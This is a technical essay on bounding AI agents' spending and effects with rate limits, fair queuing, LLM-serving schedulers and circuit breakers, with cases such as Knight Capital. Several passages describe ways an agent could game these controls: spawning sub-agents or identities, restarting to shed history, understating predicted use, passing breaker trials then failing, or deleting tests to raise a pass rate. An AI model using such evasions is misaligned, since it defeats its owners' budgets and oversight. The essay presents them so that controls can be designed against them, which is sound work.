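Anthropic had a version of this problem with its own customers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that the company announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, in addition to its five-hour limits. Some subscribers had been running Claude Code 24 hours a day. A week contains almost 34 five-hour periods, so a subscriber who never stopped could use almost 34 times the five-hour allowance in a week. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. The company expected the new limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers.

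Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing a larger group for the behaviour of a few, and VentureBeat pointed out that companies with long-running projects could reach their limits much sooner. A longer window restricts a subscriber with a large, legitimate job just as it restricts one who is exploiting a flat price.

A weekly limit also refills, so a patient user can exhaust it 52 times a year. Longer windows lower the rate an agent can sustain, but only a budget that never refills caps the total. Campaigns paced to stay under a limit matter most when their actions are irreversible. The section on irreversible actions includes measurements of one such campaign.

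### Short pulses with a low average

Some harm depends on the size of a burst and hardly at all on the average rate. A computer using TCP, the protocol for most internet downloads, slows down when packets go missing, and after heavy losses it stops sending for a while, normally at least a second. In *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003) showed that brief, well-timed bursts of traffic could force the computer to stop again and again.

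In one experiment between two Swiss universities, the bursts of attack traffic averaged 909 kilobits a second, about 9% of the capacity of the victim's 10-megabit network. The victim's download speed fell from 9.8 megabits a second to 1.2.

A detector that measured traffic over longer periods mostly missed the bursts. In one set of simulations, it began to react only when bursts lasted about 300 milliseconds, though much shorter ones did serious damage. Measuring over shorter periods would catch more bursts but also flag many honest senders whose traffic is uneven. Kuzmanovic and Knightly also tried making computers wait for random lengths of time after a loss, and concluded that both defences could reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

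They noted that regular bursts can be harmful even when nobody intends an attack, and an agent could easily produce them. Suppose the coding agent runs a heavy database query every ten minutes, and each query blocks the shop's checkout for fifteen seconds. The database is busy with these queries only 2.5% of the time, but many customers see an error.

The usual fix is to measure at several timescales at once. *Multi timescale bandwidth profile and its application for burst-aware fairness* (Nádas, Varga and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-rate meter this way, for example with buckets for 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 seconds. To get a given priority, a packet needs enough credits in all four of that priority's buckets, and the meter deducts the packet's size from each. Longer timescales have lower permitted rates. In a worked example, five senders share a 10-gigabit link. A sender that has been idle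 can start at 6 gigabits a second, but its speed drops to 4 and then 3 as it keeps sending, and its guaranteed long-run average is 2.

Nádas and colleagues designed the scheme to be fair to occasional senders, not to stop attacks, and tested it in an idealised simulation. It works as a defence only if the shortest bucket holds less than the smallest harmful burst, and an honest agent may sometimes need more than that. A strict short-term limit is less disruptive if the program delays actions instead of refusing them, since a few seconds rarely matter to an agent. But if a single query can block the checkout, the owner has to restrict the query itself.

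### More agents, more buckets

If every agent has its own bucket, *N* agents can spend *N*(*b* + *rτ*) credits between them. Ten agents with the email bucket above could send 300 emails in the first hour and 72,200 in thirty days. Cloudflare's system counts requests by IP address, so a sender gets a separate allowance for each address it uses.

The fix is to apply the limit to the owner, the person or company responsible for the agents. Anthropic sets its rate limits for a whole organisation, so a company doesn't get more capacity by starting more agents. This works as long as becoming a new owner is much harder than starting a new agent. But one busy agent can use up the capacity the others need, and agents can get around schemes for sharing it fairly by creating extra identities.

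### Minute, day and whole-run limits for the coding agent

Suppose the move to the new library went well, and the company keeps the coding agent on for a month to maintain the shop, as a single run. The company expects to spend about $10 a day and approves $300. The agent and its two sub-agents share three limits, all measured in dollars:

- The minute bucket holds $1 and refills at 40 cents a minute, twice the agents' normal pace.
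- The day bucket holds $20 and refills at $20 a day.
- The whole-run budget is $300 and never refills.

An action goes ahead only if all three can cover its price, which the program then deducts from each. If the program deducted from the minute bucket before checking the day bucket, an action refused by the day bucket would still use up credits. The minute bucket's capacity must be at least the price of the most expensive permitted action, here a $0.50 model call. Heinanen and Guerin recommend the same for packets, because a bucket smaller than the largest packet would never let it through.

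The table gives the most that each limit would allow on its own if both buckets start full:

| Time since the start | Minute bucket | Day bucket | Whole-run budget | Tightest limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 minute | $1.40 | $20.01 | $300 | Minute |
| 10 minutes | $5.00 | $20.14 | $300 | Minute |
| 1 hour | $25.00 | $20.83 | $300 | Day |
| 1 day | $577 | $40 | $300 | Day |
| 7 days | $4,033 | $160 | $300 | Day |
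| 14 days | $8,065 | $300 | $300 | Day and whole run |
| 30 days | $17,281 | $620 | $300 | Whole run |

If the agents spend as fast as they can, the minute bucket is the tightest limit for the first 49 minutes. The day bucket is then the tightest limit until day 14, when the $300 runs out. At their normal pace of 20 cents a minute, the agents stay within the minute bucket and empty the day bucket after about an hour and 47 minutes of continuous work. After that, they can afford one average step about every seven minutes.

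The day bucket does the most to limit overnight spending. If the agents get stuck in an expensive loop at six in the evening and nobody checks until nine the next morning, they can spend at most $32.50. With only the minute bucket, they could spend $361, and with only the whole-run budget, the full $300.

The day bucket allows $40 in the first 24 hours, not $20, because the agents can spend the full bucket and then everything that refills. If the company can't accept more than $20 in any 24 hours, it should set both the capacity and the daily refill to $10. The agents could then still spend their expected $10 a day, but they would have little room to catch up after a slow week.

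A separate bucket with ten credits and no refill is enough to enforce the owner's limit of ten emails per run, perhaps with a peak limit so that they don't all go out at once.

Without the $300 budget, the day bucket would allow $620 in thirty days and $7,320 in a year. Halving its refill to $10 a day would still allow $3,670 a year. A $300 budget that renews every month is also a slow refill, and it allows $3,600 a year. If the company wants the total to stay at $300, the budget should increase only when a person decides to raise it.

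## Sharing capacity between agents with fair queuing

When several agents share one limit, an agent that makes many requests can leave little for the others. Suppose three agents share a limit of 60 model calls a minute. One sends 10 requests a minute, another sends 20 and the third sends 70. If the program around the models serves requests in order of arrival until it reaches the limit and rejects the rest, each agent gets about 60% of its requests served, or 6, 12 and 42 calls. If the third agent then gets stuck in a loop and sends 700 requests a minute, it gets more than 57 of the 60 calls, and the other two get fewer than three between them.

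Nagle proposed that packet switches keep a separate queue for each sender, so that senders would not benefit from flooding the switch. The switch takes one packet from each queue in turn, skipping the empty ones. A sender that floods the switch only makes its own queue longer. If the switch runs out of storage, it drops the last packet in the longest queue. A sender then does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting, which is also good for the network.

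A company can treat model calls the same way, with one queue for each agent. Its own program can hold the queues and forward calls to the provider, so the company doesn't need to run the model.

### Max-min fairness

An equal split of the 60 calls gives each agent 20. The first agent needs only 10, which leaves 50 for the other two, or 25 each. The second agent needs only 20, so the third gets the remaining 30, even if it asks for 700.

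This allocation is *max-min fair*. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) defines this to mean that no user gets more than it requests, and no other allocation that follows this rule has a higher minimum. The same must hold for the remaining users after removing the user with the smallest allocation and the capacity it uses. With a single resource, each user gets the smaller of its request and a common fair share (here 30).

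The definition assumes that all users have an equal right to the capacity. An owner who wants unequal shares can give each agent a weight. If the total capacity is *C*, an agent with weight *w* is guaranteed at least *Cw*/*W*, where *W* is the sum of all the weights.

### Charging by size

Taking turns is fair only if the turns are the same size. If one agent's calls use 40,000 tokens each and another's use 400, alternating between them gives the first agent a hundred times as many tokens. Bennett and Zhang point out in *WF2Q* that a sender can exploit this by combining small packets into large ones. An agent could similarly put ten questions into one prompt.

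The remedy is to account for packet size. In the ideal scheme of Demers and colleagues, the switch sends one bit from each active sender in turn, so each of *N* active senders gets 1/*N* of the capacity at every moment. Later writers made the units infinitely small, which gives the *fluid* scheme. A real switch has to send whole packets, so it calculates when each packet would finish in the ideal scheme and sends the one with the earliest finish time first.

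The program keeps a round number *R*, which rises by one whenever every active sender has received one unit of service. When a request of size *P* arrives at time *t*, the program gives it a start number *S* = max(*F*′, *R*(*t*)), where *F*′ is the finish number of the same sender's previous request. The new request's finish number is *F* = *S* + *P*. Whenever the server becomes free, it takes the waiting request with the smallest *F*.

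Suppose a server processes 1,000 tokens a second, one request at a time. At time zero, agent A submits a request of 6,000 tokens, B one of 2,000 and C one of 3,000. Counting in thousands, their finish numbers are 6, 2 and 3, so the server completes B's request after 2 seconds, C's after 5 and A's after 11. In the ideal scheme, B would finish after 6 seconds, C after 8 and A after 11, so serving the requests one at a time finishes B and C sooner without delaying A.

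If B submits another 2,000 tokens just as its first request finishes, the new request starts from B's earlier finish number of 2 and gets the number 4. It goes after C but before A, so B can't get ahead of every other agent by splitting its work into small requests.

This version has a flaw when the shares are unequal. Bennett and Zhang give an example with eleven senders, where one has half the capacity and the other ten have 5% each. If the large sender has eleven packets ready and the others have one each, the switch sends ten of the large sender's packets in a row before sending any of the others'. The switch can avoid this by considering only packets that would already have started in the fluid scheme. The large sender's packets then alternate with the others'.

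### Deficit round robin

Keeping requests sorted by finish number takes more work as the number of senders grows, which mattered for fast switches in the 1990s. Shreedhar and Varghese, in *Efficient Fair Queuing using Deficit Round Robin*, avoid the sorting. Each queue has a counter that starts at zero and an allowance for each round, called its quantum. When a queue's turn comes, the switch takes these steps:

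1. It adds the quantum to the queue's counter.
2. It sends packets from the front of the queue for as long as the counter covers their size, and deducts each one.
3. If packets remain, it keeps the rest of the counter for the next round. If the queue is empty, it resets the counter to zero.

Suppose the quantum is 500 bytes and a queue holds packets of 200, 750 and 20 bytes. In the first round, the switch sends the 200-byte packet, which leaves 300 bytes on the counter, too few for the 750-byte packet. In the second round, the counter rises to 800. The switch sends the 750-byte packet and then the 20-byte one, and discards the remaining 30 bytes of credit because the queue is empty. An idle sender therefore can't save up credit for a burst, as it could with a token bucket.

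Shreedhar and Varghese proved that, under deficit round robin, a sender with packets always waiting stays within one maximum-size packet of its intended share, however many rounds pass. They also simulated twenty senders, one of which sent packets three times as fast as the rest. That sender took a much larger share than the others under first-come, first-served scheduling, but all twenty got nearly the same share under deficit round robin.

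The weakness is that a small request may have to wait while every other queue uses a full quantum. Shreedhar and Varghese recommend a quantum at least as large as the largest packet, so with five agents and calls of up to 40,000 tokens, a 400-token call could wait behind 160,000 tokens from the other four. That delay is acceptable for overnight work, but scheduling by finish number is better when someone is waiting for a short answer.

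### How long an agent can wait

A fair queue guarantees an agent a minimum speed, but it does not limit how long a request waits, because the agent's own earlier requests may be ahead of it. Parekh and Gallager (1991), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, limited this wait by putting a token bucket in front of the queue.

Let σ be the bucket's capacity and ρ its refill rate (*b* and *r* in the section on token buckets), and let *g* be the service rate the fair queue guarantees the sender. If *g* is at least ρ, the sender never has more than σ waiting, and nothing waits longer than σ/*g* in the fluid scheme.

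The proof starts at the last moment when the sender had nothing waiting. In the next *s* seconds, the sender can add at most σ + ρ*s*. The queue serves at least *gs*, which is no less than ρ*s*, so at most σ is left waiting. Since the queue clears that amount at speed *g* or faster, the wait is at most σ/*g*. Parekh and Gallager (1993) showed in a companion paper of the same title that serving whole packets adds at most the time to send one maximum-size packet.

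Suppose five agents with equal weights share a server that processes 10,000 tokens a second, so each is guaranteed 2,000. One agent has a bucket that holds 60,000 tokens' worth of credits and refills at 1,500 a second. In the fluid scheme, each of its requests finishes within 30 seconds of passing the bucket. A real scheduler can add up to the time the server takes to process its largest request, which is 4 seconds for 40,000 tokens, so the real limit is 34 seconds. This limit holds even if the other four agents have no buckets and flood the server.

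The guarantee needs both the bucket and the fair queue. Without the bucket, the agent could put 600,000 tokens into its own queue and wait five minutes for the last of them. Without the fair queue, another agent could submit six million tokens just ahead of it, and those would take ten minutes to process.

The calculation also assumes a server with a fixed speed. Model servers slow down when prompts are long, so an owner who wants a dependable limit has to calculate it from the lowest speed the server is likely to reach.

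### Extra identities

Because a fair queue gives each user a share, an agent can get more capacity by appearing to be several users. Suppose four agents share a server and one of them starts six sub-agents. If all ten have their own queues, that agent and its sub-agents together get 70% of the capacity instead of 25%.

Nagle recognised that a malicious computer could do this by forging many source addresses, but set the matter aside as a security problem. Demers and colleagues considered four ways of defining a user and found a weakness in each. All four have close equivalents among agents:

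| Who gets one share | Weakness in a network | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each sending computer | A busy file server gets too little | An agent that works for a whole team gets no more than one that works for one person |
| Each receiving computer | A hostile sender can use up the receiver's share | One agent can use up a shared tool's allowance |
| Each process on a computer | People start more processes | Agents start more sub-agents |
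| Each pair of sender and receiver | A sender can take unlimited capacity by contacting many receivers | An agent can open sessions with many tools |

Demers and colleagues chose pairs as the best compromise, since a switch has little information beyond the addresses on a packet. The program that runs agents has more, because it can record which run each sub-agent belongs to. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair share as an equal share of the server for each run, divided among the run's active sub-agents. In the example, the agent and its six sub-agents would together get 25%.

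An owner could still get ten shares by starting ten separate runs, so when dividing capacity between customers, the scheduler has to assign shares to owners rather than runs, as with token buckets.

### Inflated requests

Agents often need several resources at once, such as memory and processor cores, and an owner may not know how much of each an agent needs. *Dominant resource fairness*, which Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in 2011, extends fair sharing to multiple resources. For each agent, the scheduler finds the resource that the agent uses the largest fraction of, then makes these fractions equal across agents.

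For example, the two agents might share a machine with 40 cores and 40 gigabytes of memory. Each of the reading agent's tasks needs 1 core and 4 gigabytes, and each of the testing agent's tasks needs 8 cores and 2 gigabytes. The rule allows eight reading tasks and four testing tasks, which use the whole machine. The reading agent gets 80% of the memory, and the testing agent gets 80% of the cores. Splitting the machine in half would allow only five reading tasks and two testing tasks.

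If the reader falsely reported that each task needs 4 cores, the rule would give it enough for only five tasks, three fewer than if it had told the truth. Exaggerating its need for memory would not help either, because each task would then count for more of the resource the rule uses to compare the two agents.

The example relies on each agent needing resources in fixed proportions. Agents that use language models don't fit this well. While a tool is running, an agent may need no computation but still occupy memory on the model server, and its next call may need a lot of both. The rule also doesn't account for extra identities, so the scheduler still needs information about which agents belong together.

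### Schedulers for language models

A model server can't tell how long a reply will be before generating it, whereas a switch can read a packet's size before sending it. The server therefore can't calculate an exact finish number in advance or check whether a deficit counter covers the next request. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a *virtual token counter*, which adds tokens to each client's running total as the server processes them. Output tokens count for more than input tokens, and the client with the lowest total is served next. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises its counter so that it doesn't get a long period of priority for having been away.

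Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how much the service two clients receive can differ while both have requests waiting, and this limit is at most twice the best possible one. But switching between clients can force the server to discard stored computation that it would soon have reused. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) presents a method that takes this stored computation into account and reports up to 2.87 times the throughput of the virtual token counter.

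Neither method treats an agent's run as a unit. In a long run, a short delay before each call adds up. *Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ranks each call by how much processing time its whole program has already used, and gives priority to the programs that have used the least. In a small example with two long programs and two short ones, this cut the total waiting time from 18 units to 12. In tests, the system completed 4 to 15 times as many programs as vLLM, a widely used model server, at the same delay.

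An agent could game such a ranking by restarting as a new program with no history. Recording the history under the owner would prevent this.

*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the finish-time rule to whole agents, each made up of many parallel model calls. When an agent arrives, the scheduler predicts how much of the server's capacity it will use in total. It then works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing and, in that order, gives each agent as much of the server as it can use. This uses the effect shown in the example with A, B and C. With two document-merging agents, the average completion time fell from 210 seconds to 166, and neither finished later than under equal sharing.

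*Justitia* measures a call's resource use as memory multiplied by time. For a call with *p* input tokens and *d* output tokens, this is about *pd* + *d*²/2, because the server holds the whole text in memory while it writes each new token. With 1,000 input tokens, doubling the reply from 500 to 1,000 tokens makes this figure 2.4 times as large. With the virtual token counter's formula, which Yang and colleagues give as *p* + 2*d*, the figure would be only 1.5 times as large.

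In a test with 300 agents, the average completion time was 57.5% lower than with the virtual token counter, and 92% of the agents finished no later. The worst-affected agent took 26% longer. Yang and colleagues also proved that no agent finishes more than a fixed time after it would have under ideal sharing. A scheduler that always favours the shortest job has no such limit, so a steady supply of small jobs can delay a large one forever.

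The method depends on predictions of each agent's resource use, which were off by 53% on average. When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the true values by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. Random errors partly cancel out, but an agent that deliberately made its work look small would be underestimated every time. Counting the difference between predicted and actual use against the owner's next run would remove most of the advantage.

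Duru, a system by Lee and colleagues, compares the work a run has completed with the work it would have completed under equal sharing, and makes no predictions. If a run was entitled to a quarter of the server and has had a request waiting or in progress for 60 minutes, it should have completed 15 minutes' worth of work. If it has completed only 5, its score is 15 divided by 5, or 3. Duru serves the runs with the highest scores first and, when memory is full, makes an exception for a waiting run whose score has reached 1.

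Making servers more efficient can worsen these scores. The scheduler Continuum keeps an agent's data in memory while the agent's tools run, so that the agent can resume quickly. On a set of recorded coding sessions, Continuum had up to 1.5 times the throughput of first-come, first-served scheduling. But as the load grew, its 99th-percentile score, which only the worst-treated 1% of agents exceed, rose from 2.7 to 22.9, because agents already in memory kept their places while others waited.

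Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru lowered the 99th-percentile score by an average of 44.4%, with 91.8% to 127.4% of the comparison system's throughput. The score got worse in one combination because long prompts slowed down the agents running alongside them, which reordering could not prevent. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of traffic, 97.4% of agents under Duru completed their model calls within five times as long as they would have needed alone, compared with 93.4% under NVIDIA's Dynamo. Duru used 76 processors on average and Dynamo used 89.

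Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested ordinary workloads, so their results show how well the schedulers handle accidental unfairness. Predictions about how the schedulers would handle agents that try to gain priority still rest largely on reasoning from the rules.

### Idle capacity

A fair queue protects agents from each other but does not cap any agent's total usage. Most fair queues are *work-conserving*, which means the server is never idle while a request is waiting. If four of the five agents in the earlier example stop for the night, the fifth can use all 10,000 tokens a second. In eight hours, it could process 288 million tokens, five times its guaranteed share. Even if the other four kept running, it could process 57.6 million.

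Handing out spare capacity benefits whoever runs the server and takes nothing away from the other clients. Sheng and colleagues criticise limits on requests per minute because these limits turn clients away while expensive processors are idle.

Fair queuing also doesn't penalize a sender for past use. Parekh and Gallager describe two senders with equal shares, one of which is the only one sending for the first 900 seconds. When the second starts, a competing method called virtual clock would make the first wait until 450 of the second sender's packets had gone through. Fair queuing alternates between the two from that point on. Parekh and Gallager consider this an advantage, since the first sender had not taken capacity from anyone.

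For an owner who pays for every token, the night's work costs the same whether or not anyone else wanted the server, so the program should check the cumulative budget before it queues a call. With a $20 budget, the coding agent may use idle capacity to finish sooner, but it still stops at $20.

Sharing capacity fairly does even less to limit agents' effects on the outside world. If three agents each want to send 1,000 emails, a fair queue only affects the order in which all 3,000 go out.

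## Stopping a run with circuit breakers

The circuit breaker, which stops a run at a sign of trouble, is older than AI agents. According to Semicolony's *Circuit breaker*, Michael Nygard introduced the term to software in the 2007 book *Release It!*, and a code library Netflix released in 2012 made breakers standard in large online services.

Nygard wanted to stop failures from spreading. A program that calls a service over a network may wait a long time for an answer that never comes. If thousands of callers are waiting at once, they can use up their own memory and connections and fail too. A breaker makes the callers give up quickly, which also gives the service a chance to recover. When the caller is an agent, its owner usually wants to limit the damage the agent does, and breakers are less reliable for that.

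### Closed, open and half-open

As in an electrical circuit, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one blocks them. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) gives a simple version in code:

1. While the breaker is closed, it passes each call to the service and counts failures. A success sets the count back to zero.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, such as five, the breaker opens. Every further call gets an error at once, without reaching the service.
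3. After a cool-down, the breaker becomes half-open and allows a trial call. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the cool-down starts again.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that counts only failures within a set period, so that a few old ones don't add up. A breaker can also trip at a failure rate, such as 50%, or have separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Errors that are a normal part of the job, such as a failing test for the coding agent, shouldn't count at all, but a test server that doesn't answer is a reason to stop.

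Suppose the test server goes down for an hour, and the testing agent calls it every 90 seconds at ten cents a step. Without a breaker, the agent makes 40 useless calls and spends $4. With a threshold of five failures and a ten-minute cool-down, it makes ten calls and spends $1. But the program has to pause the agent while the breaker is open. Otherwise the agent could spend money retrying refused calls, as it could with a token bucket.

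### Retries that multiply

Software often retries failed calls automatically, which works well for brief faults but can make an overload much worse. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large services running, describes a database beneath three layers of software. If each layer makes up to four attempts, one user click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

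An agent can add its own layers of retries. If the model also tries the tool four times, the total rises to 256 calls, and if a parent agent starts the failed sub-agent four times, it rises to 1,024. A breaker at the top of the original three layers would count one failure for every 64 calls, so with a threshold of five it would let through 320 calls before tripping. The breaker should therefore sit next to the service, where it can count every attempt.

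Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, describes two limits on retries. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the first limit alone, a client whose calls nearly all fail sends almost three times its normal traffic. With both limits, it sends at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times its normal traffic. Google also allows retries only in the layer directly above the one that refused the request. If its retries fail, that layer passes up an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry".

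Google calls such limits retry budgets, but they refill. One example in *Addressing Cascading Failures* allows 60 retries a minute, or 86,400 a day. An owner who pays for each attempt therefore also needs a cumulative budget.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes an experiment that deliberately caused one. A client sent a database about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds.

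The database did not recover during the 500-second test, even after it regained its full processing power. The client was making about 20,000 attempts a second, but only about 600 succeeded. In other tests, the database recovered when the cut lasted nine seconds, when it was 78% instead of 80%, or when the normal load was about 30% lower. Huang and colleagues also found 21 probable metastable failures in public incident reports, and retries sustained more than half of them.

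They proved that a service will always recover if its normal load is below *C*/(*w*₁*w*₂), where *C* is its normal capacity, *w*₁ is the most that retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and *w*₂ is the most that overload can divide the capacity. If capacity doesn't fall, the service is safe below a third of its capacity when each request gets at most two retries, and up to about 90% with Google's 10% limit on retries. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Real services are harder to analyse. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a service is at risk.

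Breakers can end this kind of failure by cutting off the retries, but only if they reduce the load enough. In one of Google's examples, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second has only a tenth of its servers working, so traffic must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before it can recover. If every agent's breaker then closes at once, the backlog may overload the service again. Randomly varied cool-downs and a gradual return to normal traffic reduce that risk.

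A single run may have a similar problem after a long outage. The agent's history is then full of error messages, which make each call more expensive and may lead the model to keep working around a fault that no longer exists. Restarting from a clean summary could help more than waiting.

### Losses before the breaker trips

Suppose a breaker trips when it registers a loss of *R*. The agent loses money at a steady rate *s*, and each loss takes time *L* to appear in the breaker's figures. The real loss reaches *R* at time *R*/*s*, but the breaker trips at *R*/*s* + *L*. By then, the agent has lost *s*(*R*/*s* + *L*) = *R* + *sL*.

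For example, a purchasing agent misreads a stock list and orders $400 of unwanted parts every minute. The breaker trips when reported unwanted orders reach $2,000, but the reports arrive an hour late, so the agent spends $2,000 + $400 × 60 = $26,000. Halving the threshold would save only $1,000, while cutting the delay to five minutes would save $22,000. If the supplier doesn't accept returns, the breaker can't recover the money already spent.

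The delay is the time from the action until the agent stops, including the time it takes someone to read an alert or cancel queued orders. The delay matters even more if losses are speeding up. If they double every ten minutes, an hour's delay multiplies the loss by 2⁶ = 64, so the $2,000 becomes $128,000.

A token bucket limits how much the agent can spend during the delay. With capacity *b* and refill rate *r*, the total loss is at most *R* + *b* + *rL*. If the bucket holds $800 and refills at $600 an hour, the agent loses at most $3,400. (The section on irreversible effects across many agents includes a simulated breaker in a fleet of purchasing agents.)

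The program can avoid the delay for total spending by reserving the price before each purchase, as the next section explains. This doesn't work for unwanted spending, because a mistaken order may go unnoticed until someone checks it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made 45 minutes of accidental trades that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, describes the failure in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

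One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in it counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, much like a cumulative budget. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, then moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code.

In July 2012, a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so that server started running the function again, without a working counter. It kept sending orders to fill 212 customer orders that Knight had already filled, and made 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

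The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a screen that showed positions only after the trades, fell behind in heavy trading and didn't display the limits. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, and an automatic breaker that tripped ten seconds later would have stopped them at about $27 million instead of $6.65 billion.

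The SEC also notes that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders that left the program with those that entered it. A breaker based on that comparison could have tripped very early, because the program was turning 212 orders into millions.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An agent's owner needs similar guidance, and ideally a single command that stops the run before anyone starts looking for the cause.

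### Checking the total before an order

In 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total. The controls must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over the financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own limit.

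The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated trading can compound quickly, and that a broker with separate controls for different exchanges has to coordinate them. An agent that buys through several tools has the same problem, since each tool may enforce its own limit while nobody enforces the total. The agent also shouldn't be able to reset its breaker or change the threshold.

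Such a rule doesn't ensure that the limits work. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists common failings, including unreasonable thresholds and checks that omit certain types of order. An agent's owner can look for similar gaps by testing every tool with an action that the limit should block.

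### Halts that traders can see coming

Stock markets also have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far. China introduced one in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 major stocks halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts that the index reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, the index took seven minutes to reach the 7% threshold. It reached both thresholds again on 7 January, ending the session after 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the breaker that day.

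Chen and colleagues argue that a breaker can make a halt more likely, an effect they call the *magnet effect*. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy stocks. They can't sell if bad news arrives while the market is closed, so they reduce their holdings as the market nears the threshold. More pessimistic investors will buy only at a lower price, so the selling pushes the market closer to a halt.

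Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) later published a version with evidence from trading in US stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Prices became more volatile as the market approached a halt, and the increase was steeper close to the threshold. This fits the model, although sharply falling markets are often volatile for other reasons.

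*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices became six times as strong when the market index came within about 3% of the threshold for the market-wide circuit breaker.

Other evidence is more favourable to breakers. The US market halted four times in ten days in March 2020, and the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found the halts effective. Its members run these breakers and so have an interest in that result. Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without them. The case against China's breaker is stronger. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that it failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. Chen advises setting thresholds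 well outside ordinary price movements and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working.

An agent working alone has no other traders to get ahead of, but agents that share a breaker might each rush to finish their purchases if they know it is about to trip. A separate rate limit for each agent would restrict this rush, and the program need not tell agents how close the breaker is to tripping. Changing what trips the breaker may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found in a theoretical model that halting trading based on volatility instead of price reduced the magnet effect.

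### Getting around a breaker

If a breaker trips after five failures in a row, an agent can fail 80% of the time without tripping it, as long as every fifth call succeeds. A breaker that trips at a 50% failure rate would stop that agent, but an agent that fails 49% of the time could still run indefinitely. The owner can add a cumulative limit, such as 50 failures per run, that a success doesn't reset.

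Counting failures separately for each tool leaves another gap. If each of twenty tools has a breaker that opens at the fifth failure, an agent can accumulate 80 failures without opening any of them, so the program should also count failures across all tools. An agent can also get past a check for identical calls by changing a word each time. A check that compares the results of the calls is harder to evade.

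An agent could also behave well only during the trial. With a ten-minute cool-down, it could pass each trial, quickly fail five times and wait for the next trial, which adds up to 720 failures a day. If the cool-down doubles after every trip, the total falls to 40. The program can also require several successes before it closes the breaker, and a person's approval after the third trip. For irreversible actions, a person should approve every reset, because the trial carries out a real action, such as a purchase.

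Finally, if all agents share one breaker for a tool, a faulty or hostile agent can send malformed requests until the breaker opens and blocks everyone from using the tool. To prevent this, the breaker shouldn't count errors that the caller caused. Each owner can also have a separate breaker, with a shared one that opens only when calls from several owners fail. As with fair queuing, this works only if an agent can't easily pose as several owners.

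### Loops that cost almost nothing

A breaker is most useful when an agent is making no progress but spending little money. Suppose an agent checks every 30 seconds for a file that will never arrive, at a tenth of a cent per check. After eight hours, it has spent 96 cents of its $20 budget and done no work. A breaker that trips after five identical results would stop it in about two minutes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of breaker the most important safety mechanism after a hard limit on steps. It suggests looking for identical outputs, the same error several times in a row, or a measure that has stopped improving, such as the share of passing tests. The share of passing tests works as a signal for the coding agent only if the agent can't raise it by deleting tests.

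*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that a scan of 6,549 agent projects found loops without effective bounds in 47, or under 1%. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends combining a no-progress detector with a budget, clearly defined end states and human approval for irreversible actions.

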